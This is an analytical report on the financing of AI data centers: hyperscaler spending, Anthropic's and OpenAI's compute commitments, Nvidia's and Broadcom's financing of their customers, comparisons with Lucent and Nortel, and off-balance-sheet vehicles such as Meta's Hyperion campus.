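# Circular deals, debt and chip depreciation as limits on AI infrastructure financing

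## How AI data centers are paid for

An AI data center is a building full of specialized chips and the power supply and cooling that keep them running. Companies use it to train AI models and run them for customers. Five large cloud and data center operators, known as hyperscalers, do most of the spending: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) puts the 2026 figure above $800 billion.

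Starting in 2025, critics raised three objections to how this spending is financed. First, chip suppliers invest in their own customers, as Nvidia did with OpenAI, so the suppliers may be funding some of the demand for their chips. Second, borrowers keep debt in separate companies, off their own balance sheets, which makes it hard for investors to see how much there is. Third, operators spread the cost of their chips over too many years, which overstates their profits. The investor Michael Burry has tried to estimate the size of the overstatement.

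### The chain of payments

People and businesses pay for AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies behind those services, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, pay much of that money to cloud operators for computing power. The cloud operators include the hyperscalers and the neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips and usually borrow to buy them. Both kinds of operator pay chipmakers such as Nvidia.

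| Party | Owns | Owes | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Nothing in the chain | Fees, mostly for what they use | AI services |
| AI companies | Models, but few chips or buildings | Years of payments for computing | Customers' fees, few of them under long contracts |
| Cloud operators | Chips and many of the buildings | Bonds, loans and rent | Payments from AI companies and other customers |
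| Outside developers and lenders | Other buildings, and the loans on them | Debt, in the developers' case | Rent and interest |
| Chipmakers | Chip designs | Manufacturing bills | Payment for chips |

Customers' fees do not yet cover what companies further along the supply chain spend, so the sector needs other funding. Catalyst's *Follow the Money*, an investor's map of the sector, distinguishes between money from outside the AI economy and money that moves between its layers. Cash from Google's advertising business comes from outside, but when Google spends it on Nvidia's chips, it moves from one layer to another.

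Anthropic's place in the chain is the easiest to see because it published its accounts in October 2026 to sell shares. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, as of the end of June, had signed about $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet begun. Anthropic owns very little itself. The capacity is on the balance sheets of other companies, which can finance it because Anthropic has promised to pay.

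Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion in its November 10 filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic must pay at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, though Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that it pays only as they deliver that capacity. Other commitments are less binding. For example, either side can cancel one agreement with SpaceX, worth $1.25 billion a month, on ninety days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

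Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put its contracted future revenue at about $10.8 billion in June. That is roughly one-eightieth of its obligations. EconoTimes reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attributed the mismatch to timing, because the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows what revenue the capacity will bring. It loses customers to competitors if it orders too little and cannot pay if it orders too much. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile.

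Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the cloud operators on the other side of these contracts, supply Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it, as Forlini (2026) described in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. According to FactSet (2026), hyperscalers as a group also rely on two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What one campus costs

In a March 2026 draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the cost of a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models, which draws as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The building costs about $11 million per megawatt, or $2.2 billion. Substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection add about $0.4 billion. He assumes that 70% of the capacity, or 140 megawatts, powers AI chips, and that the computing equipment costs about $40 million per megawatt, or $5.6 billion. The total is $8.2 billion,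 or about $41 billion per gigawatt, and two-thirds of it goes to computing equipment.

These parts age at different speeds. Global Data Center Hub found that Anthropic's chip leases run for five years and some of its power deals for twenty, which gives some sense of the gap. If the campus follows the same terms, the hardware costs $1.12 billion a year ($5.6 billion over five years), while the building and power supply cost $0.13 billion a year ($2.6 billion over twenty). Hardware is two-thirds of the purchase price but about 90% of the yearly cost, and an owner who wants to keep the building full for twenty years has to buy chips four times. Analysts dispute whether five years is the right figure for chips, and an error in it would change the yearly cost far more than a similar error in the building's lifespan.

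### From cash to debt

Hyperscalers used to pay for data centers largely out of operating cash flow, the cash that a business generates before it invests. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, a January bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, found that the five had long carried less debt than other companies, but that their capital expenditure had come to exceed their free cash flow. Free cash flow is what remains of operating cash flow after capital expenditure, so this means only that capital expenditure was taking more than half of operating cash flow.

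The hyperscalers' capital expenditure caught up with their operating cash flow during 2026. The research group Epoch AI found that capital expenditure was growing at about 70% a year and operating cash flow at about 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. At those rates, the ratio of spending to cash flow rises by 38% a year (1.70 divided by 1.23). Companies that spend 72% of their operating cash flow in one year would spend about 100% the next year and 138% the year after. Epoch AI expected spending to exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, while Advisor Perspectives (2026) put the date in the second quarter.

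Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis averaged data center builders' finances over a longer period in a November 2026 paper. From late 2024 to mid-2026, the builders invested $196.38 billion a quarter and had operating cash flow of $197.52 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026). Investment here must include more than capital expenditure, since it comes to nearly $800 billion a year, about twice what the five hyperscalers spent on capital in 2025. The builders had about $1 billion a quarter left after investing, but they also paid shareholders about $27 billion (13.6% of operating cash flow) and added about $4 billion to their cash. Net new debt of $30.17 billion a quarter covered the difference almost exactly, compared with an average of $3.23 billion a quarter from 2012 to 2018.

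So over that period the builders could, on average, have paid for their investment without new debt. They borrowed because they also wanted to keep paying shareholders. They could have redirected those payouts to investment, but that option probably won't last. At Epoch AI's growth rates, ending the payouts altogether would cover the shortfall for less than half a year.

The chipmakers in the same study, by contrast, took in $40.98 billion a quarter, invested $22.68 billion and repaid more debt than they took on. The ten companies' combined debt fell from nearly 30% of their assets in 2023 to roughly 25% in early 2026, compared with about 34% at other American companies. This is somewhat reassuring, but the economists left out future lease and purchase obligations, where much of the growth has been.

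Debt is attractive because it spreads the cost of a data center over time. Aldasoro and colleagues add that it lets companies match repayments to the long economic life of data center assets, though this argument applies better to the buildings than to the shorter-lived chips.

In 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast about $2.9 trillion of additional data center spending worldwide through 2028. Zawya reported that $1.6 trillion of this was for chips and servers and $1.3 trillion for property, construction and maintenance. The bank's analysts said in *Thoughts on the Market* that the hyperscalers' operating cash could cover about half, leaving $1.5 trillion to come from outside funding. The bank expected about $800 billion of that from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets. It expected about $200 billion from corporate bonds and about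 $150 billion from securitized debt, which packages claims on data center income for sale to investors. The remaining $350 billion or so would have to come from other sources, such as private equity.

Borrowing has since grown faster than this, and more of it has gone through public markets. Hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, and BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes bond markets as their primary source of financing. By August 2026, Goldman Sachs was tracking nearly $500 billion of AI-related debt issuance for the year, according to dwealth.news' *The AI Investment Story Moves from Equity to Debt*. That is more than two-fifths of the debt Morgan Stanley had expected over four years, although definitions differ.

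### Selling shares instead

A company can also raise money by selling new shares. It never has to repay shareholders, but the existing owners end up with a smaller part of the company. Aldasoro and colleagues wrote in January that selling shares might be neither timely nor cheap, because AI valuations were volatile and companies could sell shares only during short periods.

Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record in November 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a planned offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. Nearly all were new shares, so the proceeds would go to the company rather than to earlier investors. The sale raised $81 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). Alphabet has also raised $85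 billion in equity, The Decoder reported.

The bulletin was too pessimistic about share sales, at least for companies that investors like. But $81 billion would pay for about ten of Van Nieuwerburgh's campuses, a little over a year of what Anthropic owes, or about five weeks of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026. Share sales on this scale can supplement borrowing but are unlikely to replace it.

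### The revenue that has to repay it

Lenders and shareholders can wait for their returns, but the money must eventually come from people who pay for AI. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth fell from about 144% to about 47%. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million. The company made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit the quarter before, and blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice. It also reported $2 billion of non-cash charges tied to employee donations.

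Anthropic earns $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, slightly less than the $70.7 billion of commitments that fall due in the next twelve months. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the share sale, so it is in no immediate difficulty, but it needs to keep growing.

OpenAI's revenue may have stopped growing, at least for now. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target. These figures come from a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The report attributed the stagnation partly to the poor reception of the GPT-6.2 model. OpenAI also expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than planned, and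 was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Shares in CoreWeave fell 12% on the day of the news.

Two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting stall. Annualized revenue is an informal measure that projects revenue from a short period over a full year, and OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. The company said its enterprise revenue run rate had doubled in the third quarter, and a person familiar with its finances said it had $130 billion on its balance sheet.

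Together the two companies take in about $118 billion a year. If hyperscalers spent all $800 billion of their 2026 capital expenditure on campuses like the one above, with chips that last five years and buildings that last twenty, depreciation would be about $122 billion a year, before electricity or interest. This comparison is rough. It leaves out the hyperscalers' own products and many other customers, which also help pay for data centers, but it leaves out other years of construction and the AI companies' other expenses too.

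### Three ways finance could limit construction

Finance limits construction only where a builder could get the land, power and chips but couldn't raise the money on workable terms. This can happen when lenders refuse to lend. Van Nieuwerburgh noted in March 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and could not have supported large infrastructure loans on their own. In practice they rely on the hyperscalers' creditworthiness, so lenders are most likely to refuse projects that no hyperscaler backs.

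Lenders may also agree to finance a project but charge so much interest that it becomes unprofitable. Even if the owner of the $8.2 billion campus borrowed the entire price, one extra percentage point of interest would cost only $82 million a year. Cutting the chips' life from five years to four would cost $280 million a year, as much as a rate increase of more than three points. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate and other borrowers 6.1 points, so lenders were asking almost no premium for AI risk. Economists at the Dallas Fed are watching whether AI companies' bonds crowd out those of financial firms, which could shift part of the cost to borrowers outside the sector.

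Losses on earlier projects could also stop later ones. If customers cut their use of AI, an AI company may fail to meet its commitments and leave a cloud operator with idle capacity. Van Nieuwerburgh suggests that the operator would probably give up leased buildings before its own. The owners of the leased buildings could then default. Lenders who have just lost money tend to turn away sound projects along with weak ones. Van Nieuwerburgh points to railroads and telecommunications, where financial stress often followed rapid building on borrowed money when demand fell short of expectations. Current interest rates and loan volumes may give little warning of this, since credit can stay plentiful until the losses arrive. Regulators also can't easily see who would bear the losses. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Fed doesn’t know who’s financing the $3 trillion AI boom* that the Federal Reserve needs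 much better data on who holds the debt and the exposures.

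## Suppliers that finance their own customers

In circular financing, a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that then buys the supplier's products, directly or through other companies. The practice isn't new. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers sometimes lend to airlines. Critics worry about the AI deals because they are so large and involve so few companies. According to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*, such deals work until one partner has a problem, which then becomes a problem for both.

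### The deals of 2025

The simplest way for a supplier to finance a customer is to buy shares in it. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. A letter of intent usually doesn't oblige either side to go through with the investment.

The following month, AMD, a rival chipmaker, gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in steps as it installs up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and as AMD's share price rises. The last step requires a share price of $600, at which all the shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. AMD spends no cash on this, but its existing shareholders bear the cost because they end up owning a smaller part of the company.

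A supplier can also promise to buy what its customer can't sell. In September 2025 Nvidia, which already owned shares in CoreWeave, agreed to buy, until April 2032, any capacity CoreWeave has left over, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. The promise gives CoreWeave's lenders a minimum revenue to count on. Nvidia bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave shares in January 2026. It has since made more such promises, and its accounts for the quarter to July 2026 list $36 billion of agreements to rent capacity from cloud companies that buy its products (Nvidia, 2026). Those companies can stop serving Nvidia whenever another customer offers a better price, so Nvidia will pay most when demand from other customers is weakest.

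A supplier can also guarantee a customer's lease, which helps the customer get a building rather than chips. By July 2026 Nvidia had guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of data center leases for smaller cloud companies. Those companies had put $712 million in escrow to cover part of any loss.

OpenAI's contract with Oracle is harder to classify. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy about $300 billion of computing power over roughly five years, starting in 2027. The contract isn't circular on its own, because Oracle isn't financing OpenAI. But Oracle buys Nvidia's chips to serve OpenAI, and OpenAI pays its bills partly with money from investors, including Nvidia. With more companies in the loop, it is harder to tell how much of a given chip sale the chipmaker paid for.

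### What $10 billion per gigawatt would buy

Nvidia's letter of intent works out to an investment of $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that the company's revenue from a planned 4.25-gigawatt OpenAI campus in Ohio would be $150 billion to $200 billion, or about $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the investment would cover between 21% and 28% of the chip bill. Chips for earlier sites may cost less, which would make the share larger.

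Nvidia would pay OpenAI $10 billion for shares. OpenAI would add $25 billion to $37 billion from other sources and buy the chips, or pay a cloud operator that buys them. Nvidia would record the whole $35 billion to $47 billion as revenue. It would record the shares as an asset, so the $10 billion wouldn't reduce its profit unless the shares lost value.

Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of its products, so it would come out $16 billion to $25 billion ahead per gigawatt even if the OpenAI shares became worthless. The money it put in would then amount to a discount of 21% to 28%, which helps explain why Nvidia was willing to offer it. Someone other than Nvidia would still have to pay most of the bill.

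In November 2025 Nvidia warned investors that there was no assurance of a final agreement on the plan, and in February 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the $100 billion was "never a commitment". Nvidia invested $30 billion instead. It now expects OpenAI to install about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems by 2030, and perhaps 16, which would bring Nvidia roughly $600 billion. The $30 billion would pay for about 5% of that.

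### The Ohio guarantee

Axios reported in July 2026 that Nvidia was considering supporting OpenAI with its credit as well as its cash, through a $250 billion guarantee for the Ohio campus and a separate deal to finance $350 billion of chip purchases. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% on the morning of the report. The price of credit default swaps on its debt, which insure against a default, had its largest intraday rise since active trading began in November 2025.

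The deal Nvidia signed in August was smaller, capped at $105 billion. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. In exchange for the guarantee, the site will use Nvidia's AI systems almost exclusively. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy (Nvidia, 2026).

Nvidia's promise takes effect in nine phases, each starting when a part of the campus is complete and OpenAI's lease on it begins, so it doesn't cover construction. The first phase is due in 2028. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in November that financing, land, power and chip purchases must all be under way first, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Lenders to the project still take the risk that SB Energy builds late or not at all, but they can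 lend more cheaply because they know who will guarantee the rent afterwards.

Nvidia has to pay only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. Even then, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*, SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell. Nvidia then covers any shortfall. If the guaranteed amount on one phase were $10 billion and SB Energy recovered $6 billion, Nvidia would owe about $4 billion. Nvidia can also take over the lease, or delay a decision for up to a year while it pays the project's costs.

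The Next Web's headline goes a little too far, since Nvidia's description includes defined portions of rent and power payments and a minimum value for the property. The cap comes to about $25 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. On Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, the building and grid connection would cost about $19 billion, so the cap is probably high enough to cover a good deal of rent and power too.

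Nvidia's exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays. The guarantee ends when the 20 years are up, when OpenAI ends a lease on agreed terms, or when OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. OpenAI has promised to repay anything Nvidia pays out, but The Next Web notes that this promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

The main weakness is the plan to find another tenant if OpenAI defaults. The State of AI argued that a default would be most likely when demand from AI companies was poor and lenders were nervous, which is when few others would want 4.25 gigawatts in rural Ohio. Nobody has found a new tenant for an AI campus of that size before, so there is no price to go by. Nvidia says many kinds of customers use its chips and could take over the space. That is plausible if OpenAI fails because a competitor beats it, but much less so if the whole market shrinks.

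### Bringing in outside lenders

A week before the Ohio deal, Nvidia (2026) announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for its customers. According to Gillespie (2026), Huang said he had approached only these six firms and none had refused. The computing equipment would serve as collateral for the new debt.

Nvidia described the $500 billion as the total that several financing platforms are meant to raise over time from third parties. It said there was no single fund and no commitment to any one customer. The firms had signed memorandums of understanding, and the partnerships still depended on final agreements. Each firm will decide which projects to finance. For some projects, Nvidia may promise a minimum value for the equipment, covering up to 25% of the project. If it covered the full 25% on every project,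 its promises would total $125 billion. How much this protects lenders depends on whether Nvidia takes the first losses or shares them.

Nvidia says the platforms answer the charge of circular financing because independent investors supply the money and judge the risk. Roytburg (2026) noted that the platforms also limit Nvidia's own risk. Semafor's *Nvidia partners with lenders to finance AI infrastructure* (2026) took the decision to spread the risk as a sign that Nvidia will finance only so much alone. Both readings seem right. Outside money makes the arrangement less circular, but lenders who want Nvidia's promise before they lend still rely partly on the seller.

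### Do suppliers pay for the demand?

Critics argue that suppliers fund their customers' purchases, that the customers would not make those purchases otherwise, and that AI users will not pay enough to cover the cost. If all three claims are true, chip sales overstate demand and will fall once suppliers stop providing the money.

Suppliers fund some purchases, and the amount has risen quickly. In the six months to July 2025, Nvidia spent $1.2 billion on shares in other companies, about 1% of its revenue. That November, it answered comparisons with the telecom bubble by telling analysts, accurately at the time, that its investments were small relative to its revenue. In the six months to July 2026, it spent $42.4 billion on such shares, or 24% of its $177.8 billion revenue.

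Not all of those companies are customers, and they don't spend all of the money on chips, so 24% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. But the hyperscalers, which mostly don't need Nvidia's help, accounted for $91.8 billion of its data center revenue in those months. Nvidia's share purchases equal 58% of the $72.5 billion that came from everyone else. Tunguz (2026), an investor, calculated that revenue from this smaller group is also growing faster, at 25% from one quarter to the next, compared with 13% for the hyperscalers. He also found that Nvidia was waiting 60 days on average to collect payment, up from 45, which is a mild form of lending.

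*Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) described Nvidia's prediction of 70% growth in its next fiscal year as a reply to these critics. The prediction is a weak reply because sales that Nvidia helps to finance count toward the growth.

It is harder to establish whether customers would have bought the chips anyway. The investor Jim Chanos asked in October 2025 why sellers kept subsidizing buyers if demand for computing was really unlimited. Nvidia says AI companies have the customers but not the long credit history that lenders want. That reasonably explains why a healthy company might need a guarantee, but it also means Nvidia accepts part of the critics' point, that OpenAI could not have secured the Ohio site on the same terms without help.

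Competition between suppliers is another possible answer to Chanos. OpenAI can buy from AMD and others, so a chipmaker may offer financing to win an order that would otherwise go to a rival. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* defends the guarantee along these lines. To the extent that Futurum is right, financing affects whose chips a customer buys more than how many, so it costs suppliers money but is not much evidence about demand. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, defends the deals more simply, as companies working together to deal with a sudden change in supply and demand.

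### Anthropic's buildout as a test

The best evidence on what lenders would do without a supplier's help is the debt behind Anthropic's computing buildout, which uses a different set of chips. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure while it had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the buildout, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

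Investors led by Apollo's funds committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips, which Broadcom helps to make. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so they are never far ahead of their collateral. The debt has three parts, or tranches:

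| Tranche | Amount | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | Before B | Yes | 1 point above Treasury yields |
| A2 | $24 billion | Before B | Yes | 5.75% |
| B | $4.5 billion | After A1 and A2 | No | 8.5% |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. It then covers whatever the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. For example, if they were owed $20 billion and the equipment sold for $12 billion, Broadcom would owe them the remaining $8 billion, and the B lenders would get nothing from the sale.

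The B lenders charge 8.5%, which is 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, but Broadcom's backstop accounts for only part of the gap. The A2 lenders are also repaid first, so they would have accepted less than 8.5% even without the backstop. If they had asked for 7%, the backstop would be worth 1.25 points. Epoch AI therefore treats 2.75 points as an upper bound. On $24 billion of debt, the backstop saves at most $660 million a year in interest, which Anthropic could probably have afforded.

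The bound assumes, however, that lenders would have supplied the other $30 billion at similar rates without Broadcom. The B tranche shows only that they would lend $4.5 billion. Raising another $30 billion, almost seven times as much, might have pushed the rate above 8.5% or been impossible.

The data centers are financed in a similar way. Project companies at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and supply to Anthropic. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York, the developer TeraWulf has also promised to fund completion of the buildings, and Google received rights to TeraWulf shares in return for its support. Lenders there still charge 7.75%, which Epoch AI attributes to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's promise.

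Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power for the leading AI companies, provided that established companies are willing to back part of the risk. Outside investors put up almost all of the cash, and some of them accepted Anthropic's risk without a supplier's backing. But Broadcom backs 87% of the chip debt and Google supports the rent, so a critic could argue that the financing still depends on suppliers.

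That condition could become harder to meet as the deals grow. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want their platform to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, that would take up to $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to back about $600 billion of it to cover the same share as in the first deal. Its exposure to early deals will fall as customers pay, but probably not fast enough for it to back that much debt comfortably. Lenders would have to take much more of the risk themselves, which they may be willing to do if the first customers pay on time.

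### Lucent and Nortel

Critics often compare Nvidia with the telecom equipment makers of the late 1990s. Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to young phone and internet companies, which used the money to buy the lenders' equipment. By September 2000 Lucent had promised customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, equal to 24% of its revenue that year (about $34 billion). Nortel had extended about $3.1 billion, roughly a tenth of its revenue.

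Relative to sales, Nvidia's promises are now about as large as Lucent's were. Its guarantees could reach $118 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). That is about 25% of a year's revenue at the rate of Nvidia's latest quarter, when revenue was $115.8 billion. It excludes the $36 billion of cloud agreements and the shares Nvidia holds in AI startups and neoclouds, worth about $101 billion by Tunguz's count.

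Nvidia can afford its promises much better than Lucent could, though. Lucent generated very little cash from its operations in 2000, while Nvidia generated $74 billion in six months. None of Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee in Ohio has taken effect yet, and paying it in full would take about five months of profit at the latest rate. But Nvidia's profits depend on the same AI boom. About a sixth of its pre-tax profit in the first half of its fiscal year came from gains on shares it owns, many of them in AI companies.

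The telecom companies' problem was weak final demand. Their customers built networks faster than traffic grew, and much of the fiber lay unused for years. Winstar, a carrier to which Lucent had promised up to $2 billion, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. So far, demand for AI looks stronger. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $47 billion by May 2026, about five times its level five months earlier. But OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn, so this growth may not continue.

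Lucent's annual revenue fell by about $22 billion in two years, to roughly $12 billion, a drop far larger than the amount it had ever promised its customers in financing. Nvidia would probably also lose more in sales than on its guarantees. A fall of the same proportion would cut its annual revenue by nearly $300 billion, more than twice the maximum it could owe on all its guarantees. It would also leave Nvidia less able to support its customers just when other lenders were pulling back.

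## Borrowing through private credit and off-balance-sheet vehicles, and Oracle's debt

A company that needs a data center can borrow money to build one, or it can rent from a landlord that borrows instead. Many of these landlords are special purpose vehicles (SPVs), companies set up for a single project that own the asset and owe the debt. Lenders rely on the tenant's promise to pay rent. Because the SPV is the borrower, the debt usually stays off the tenant's balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes.

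SPVs borrow from banks, bond investors and private credit funds. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimated in *Data Centers* that about $200 billion to $250 billion of private credit was in data centers by March 2026, with the top five lenders holding 60% to 70% of the market. The landmark deal so far, for a Meta campus in Louisiana, combined ownership by a private credit firm with bonds that only large institutions can buy.

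### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta began building Hyperion, a campus of about 2 gigawatts, in December 2024 as its only owner. In October 2025 it sold 80% of the project for about $2.5 billion to funds managed by Blue Owl, a private credit firm. The joint venture, named Beignet, then sold $27.3 billion of bonds at 6.58% interest, which it will repay gradually by 2049. S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta's own rating.

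The debt is about 90% of the project's $30.4 billion value. Data center lenders more often limit loans to 70% to 80%, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. The owners together put in only $3.1 billion, so a fall of just over 10% in the campus's value would wipe out their stake.

Lenders accepted this because of Meta's promises. Meta bears the cost of delays and overruns during construction, and it is the only tenant, under five consecutive four-year leases from 2029 to 2049. It can give up all or part of the campus at each renewal, but the property then goes up for sale, and Meta must pay the difference if it sells for less than an agreed minimum. The minimum in this residual value guarantee is high enough to repay the bonds.

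If Beignet repaid its debt in equal yearly payments over the 20 years of leases, each payment would be about $2.5 billion, and it would still owe about $20 billion after eight years. If Meta left at that point and the campus sold for $15 billion, Meta would owe about $5 billion. Staying would cost Meta more than $30 billion in rent over the remaining 12 years. So the right to leave is worth something to Meta even with the guarantee.

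Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, cites Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that Beignet will have $1.12 of cash for every $1 it owes lenders. A fall of about 11% in its cash would use up the 12-cent margin, which equals about $0.3 billion a year in the example above.

Hyperion's income is rent from Meta, one of the world's most creditworthy companies, and is unlikely to fall by 11% while Meta remains a tenant and keeps paying. A margin that small would be far too little for a hotel, whose income changes every night. The danger for Hyperion's lenders comes at the renewal dates, when Meta can leave and they would have to rely on the guarantee.

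### Why Meta doesn't report this as debt

Under American accounting rules, a tenant records a lease as a liability when it begins, which for Hyperion means 2029. Even then, Meta will record only the first four years of rent. It has to include rent for later periods only if it is reasonably certain to renew, which Van Nieuwerburgh takes to mean a probability of at least 70%. It has to record a liability for the guarantee only if it will probably have to pay. Meta described such payments as "not probable" in its filing, according to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

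For example, suppose there is a 60% chance that Meta renews and a 40% chance that it leaves. A 60% chance is too low for Meta to count the renewal. If Meta leaves, suppose there is a 50% chance that the sale falls short of the guaranteed minimum. The overall chance of paying on the guarantee is then 20%, which is also too low to count. Meta would record neither the renewal nor the guarantee, although there is an 80% chance that it will pay one or the other.

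The accounts leave out a cost that Meta will most likely bear in some form. Van Nieuwerburgh goes further and argues that one of the two obligations is certain to come due. That is slightly too strong, because Meta would owe nothing if it left and the campus sold for more than the minimum.

Meta pays extra to keep Beignet's debt off its balance sheet. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Beignet's interest rate was 1.2 percentage points higher than Meta would have paid on its own bonds, which adds $5.7 billion of interest over the life of the debt. Beignet passes this extra cost on to Meta through the rent.

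Some of the extra interest was probably unnecessary. After the sale, the bonds' price rose from 100 to 110 and their yield fell to 5.68%, so investors would have accepted much less than 6.58%. The asset manager PIMCO bought nearly $18 billion of the bonds and made a profit of about $2 billion.

Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta wants to protect its share price. Investors pay more for each dollar of profit at a software company than at an infrastructure company, and heavy borrowing would make Meta look more like an infrastructure company. Meta was worth about $1.64 trillion in February 2026, so the deal would cover its cost if it prevented a fall of just 0.4% in the share price. But nobody can observe what the share price would have been without the deal, which also gives Meta the flexibility to leave.

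### Hidden debt or ordinary project finance?

Van Nieuwerburgh calls the arrangement a form of regulatory arbitrage, meaning that Meta gets most of the effect of borrowing without the accounting. As of March, the rating agency S&P had left both the later leases and the guarantee out of its measure of Meta's debt, so investors who relied on its figures would have missed them. Beignet also does not have to file annual accounts with the US securities regulator. Moody's, another rating agency, found that the hyperscalers as a group had about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets.

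One defense of this borrowing is that it isn't secret. Meta describes the guarantee in its filings, and the professional lenders could read the terms before they bought. For decades, companies have used single-project borrowers to pay for power plants and toll roads. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that the risk has gone to investors who may be well placed to hold it, such as pension funds and bond funds that don't borrow much themselves. The long repayment period also helps. According to PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026), deals like Hyperion have pushed back the date when large amounts of data center debt fall due together.

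Hyperion's debt is not hidden, but anyone who judges Meta by its reported debt alone will underestimate what it owes. The difference is manageable for Meta, because Beignet's whole debt equals less than two and a half months of Meta's capital expenditure in 2026. The same structure is riskier when the tenant is financially weaker or the contracts end before the debt matures.

The neocloud CoreWeave is an example. Schmedders points out that one of its loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it, so CoreWeave will have to find new business to make the last payments. By then its chips will be several years old. CoreWeave also earned about two-thirds of its 2025 revenue from one customer, Microsoft.

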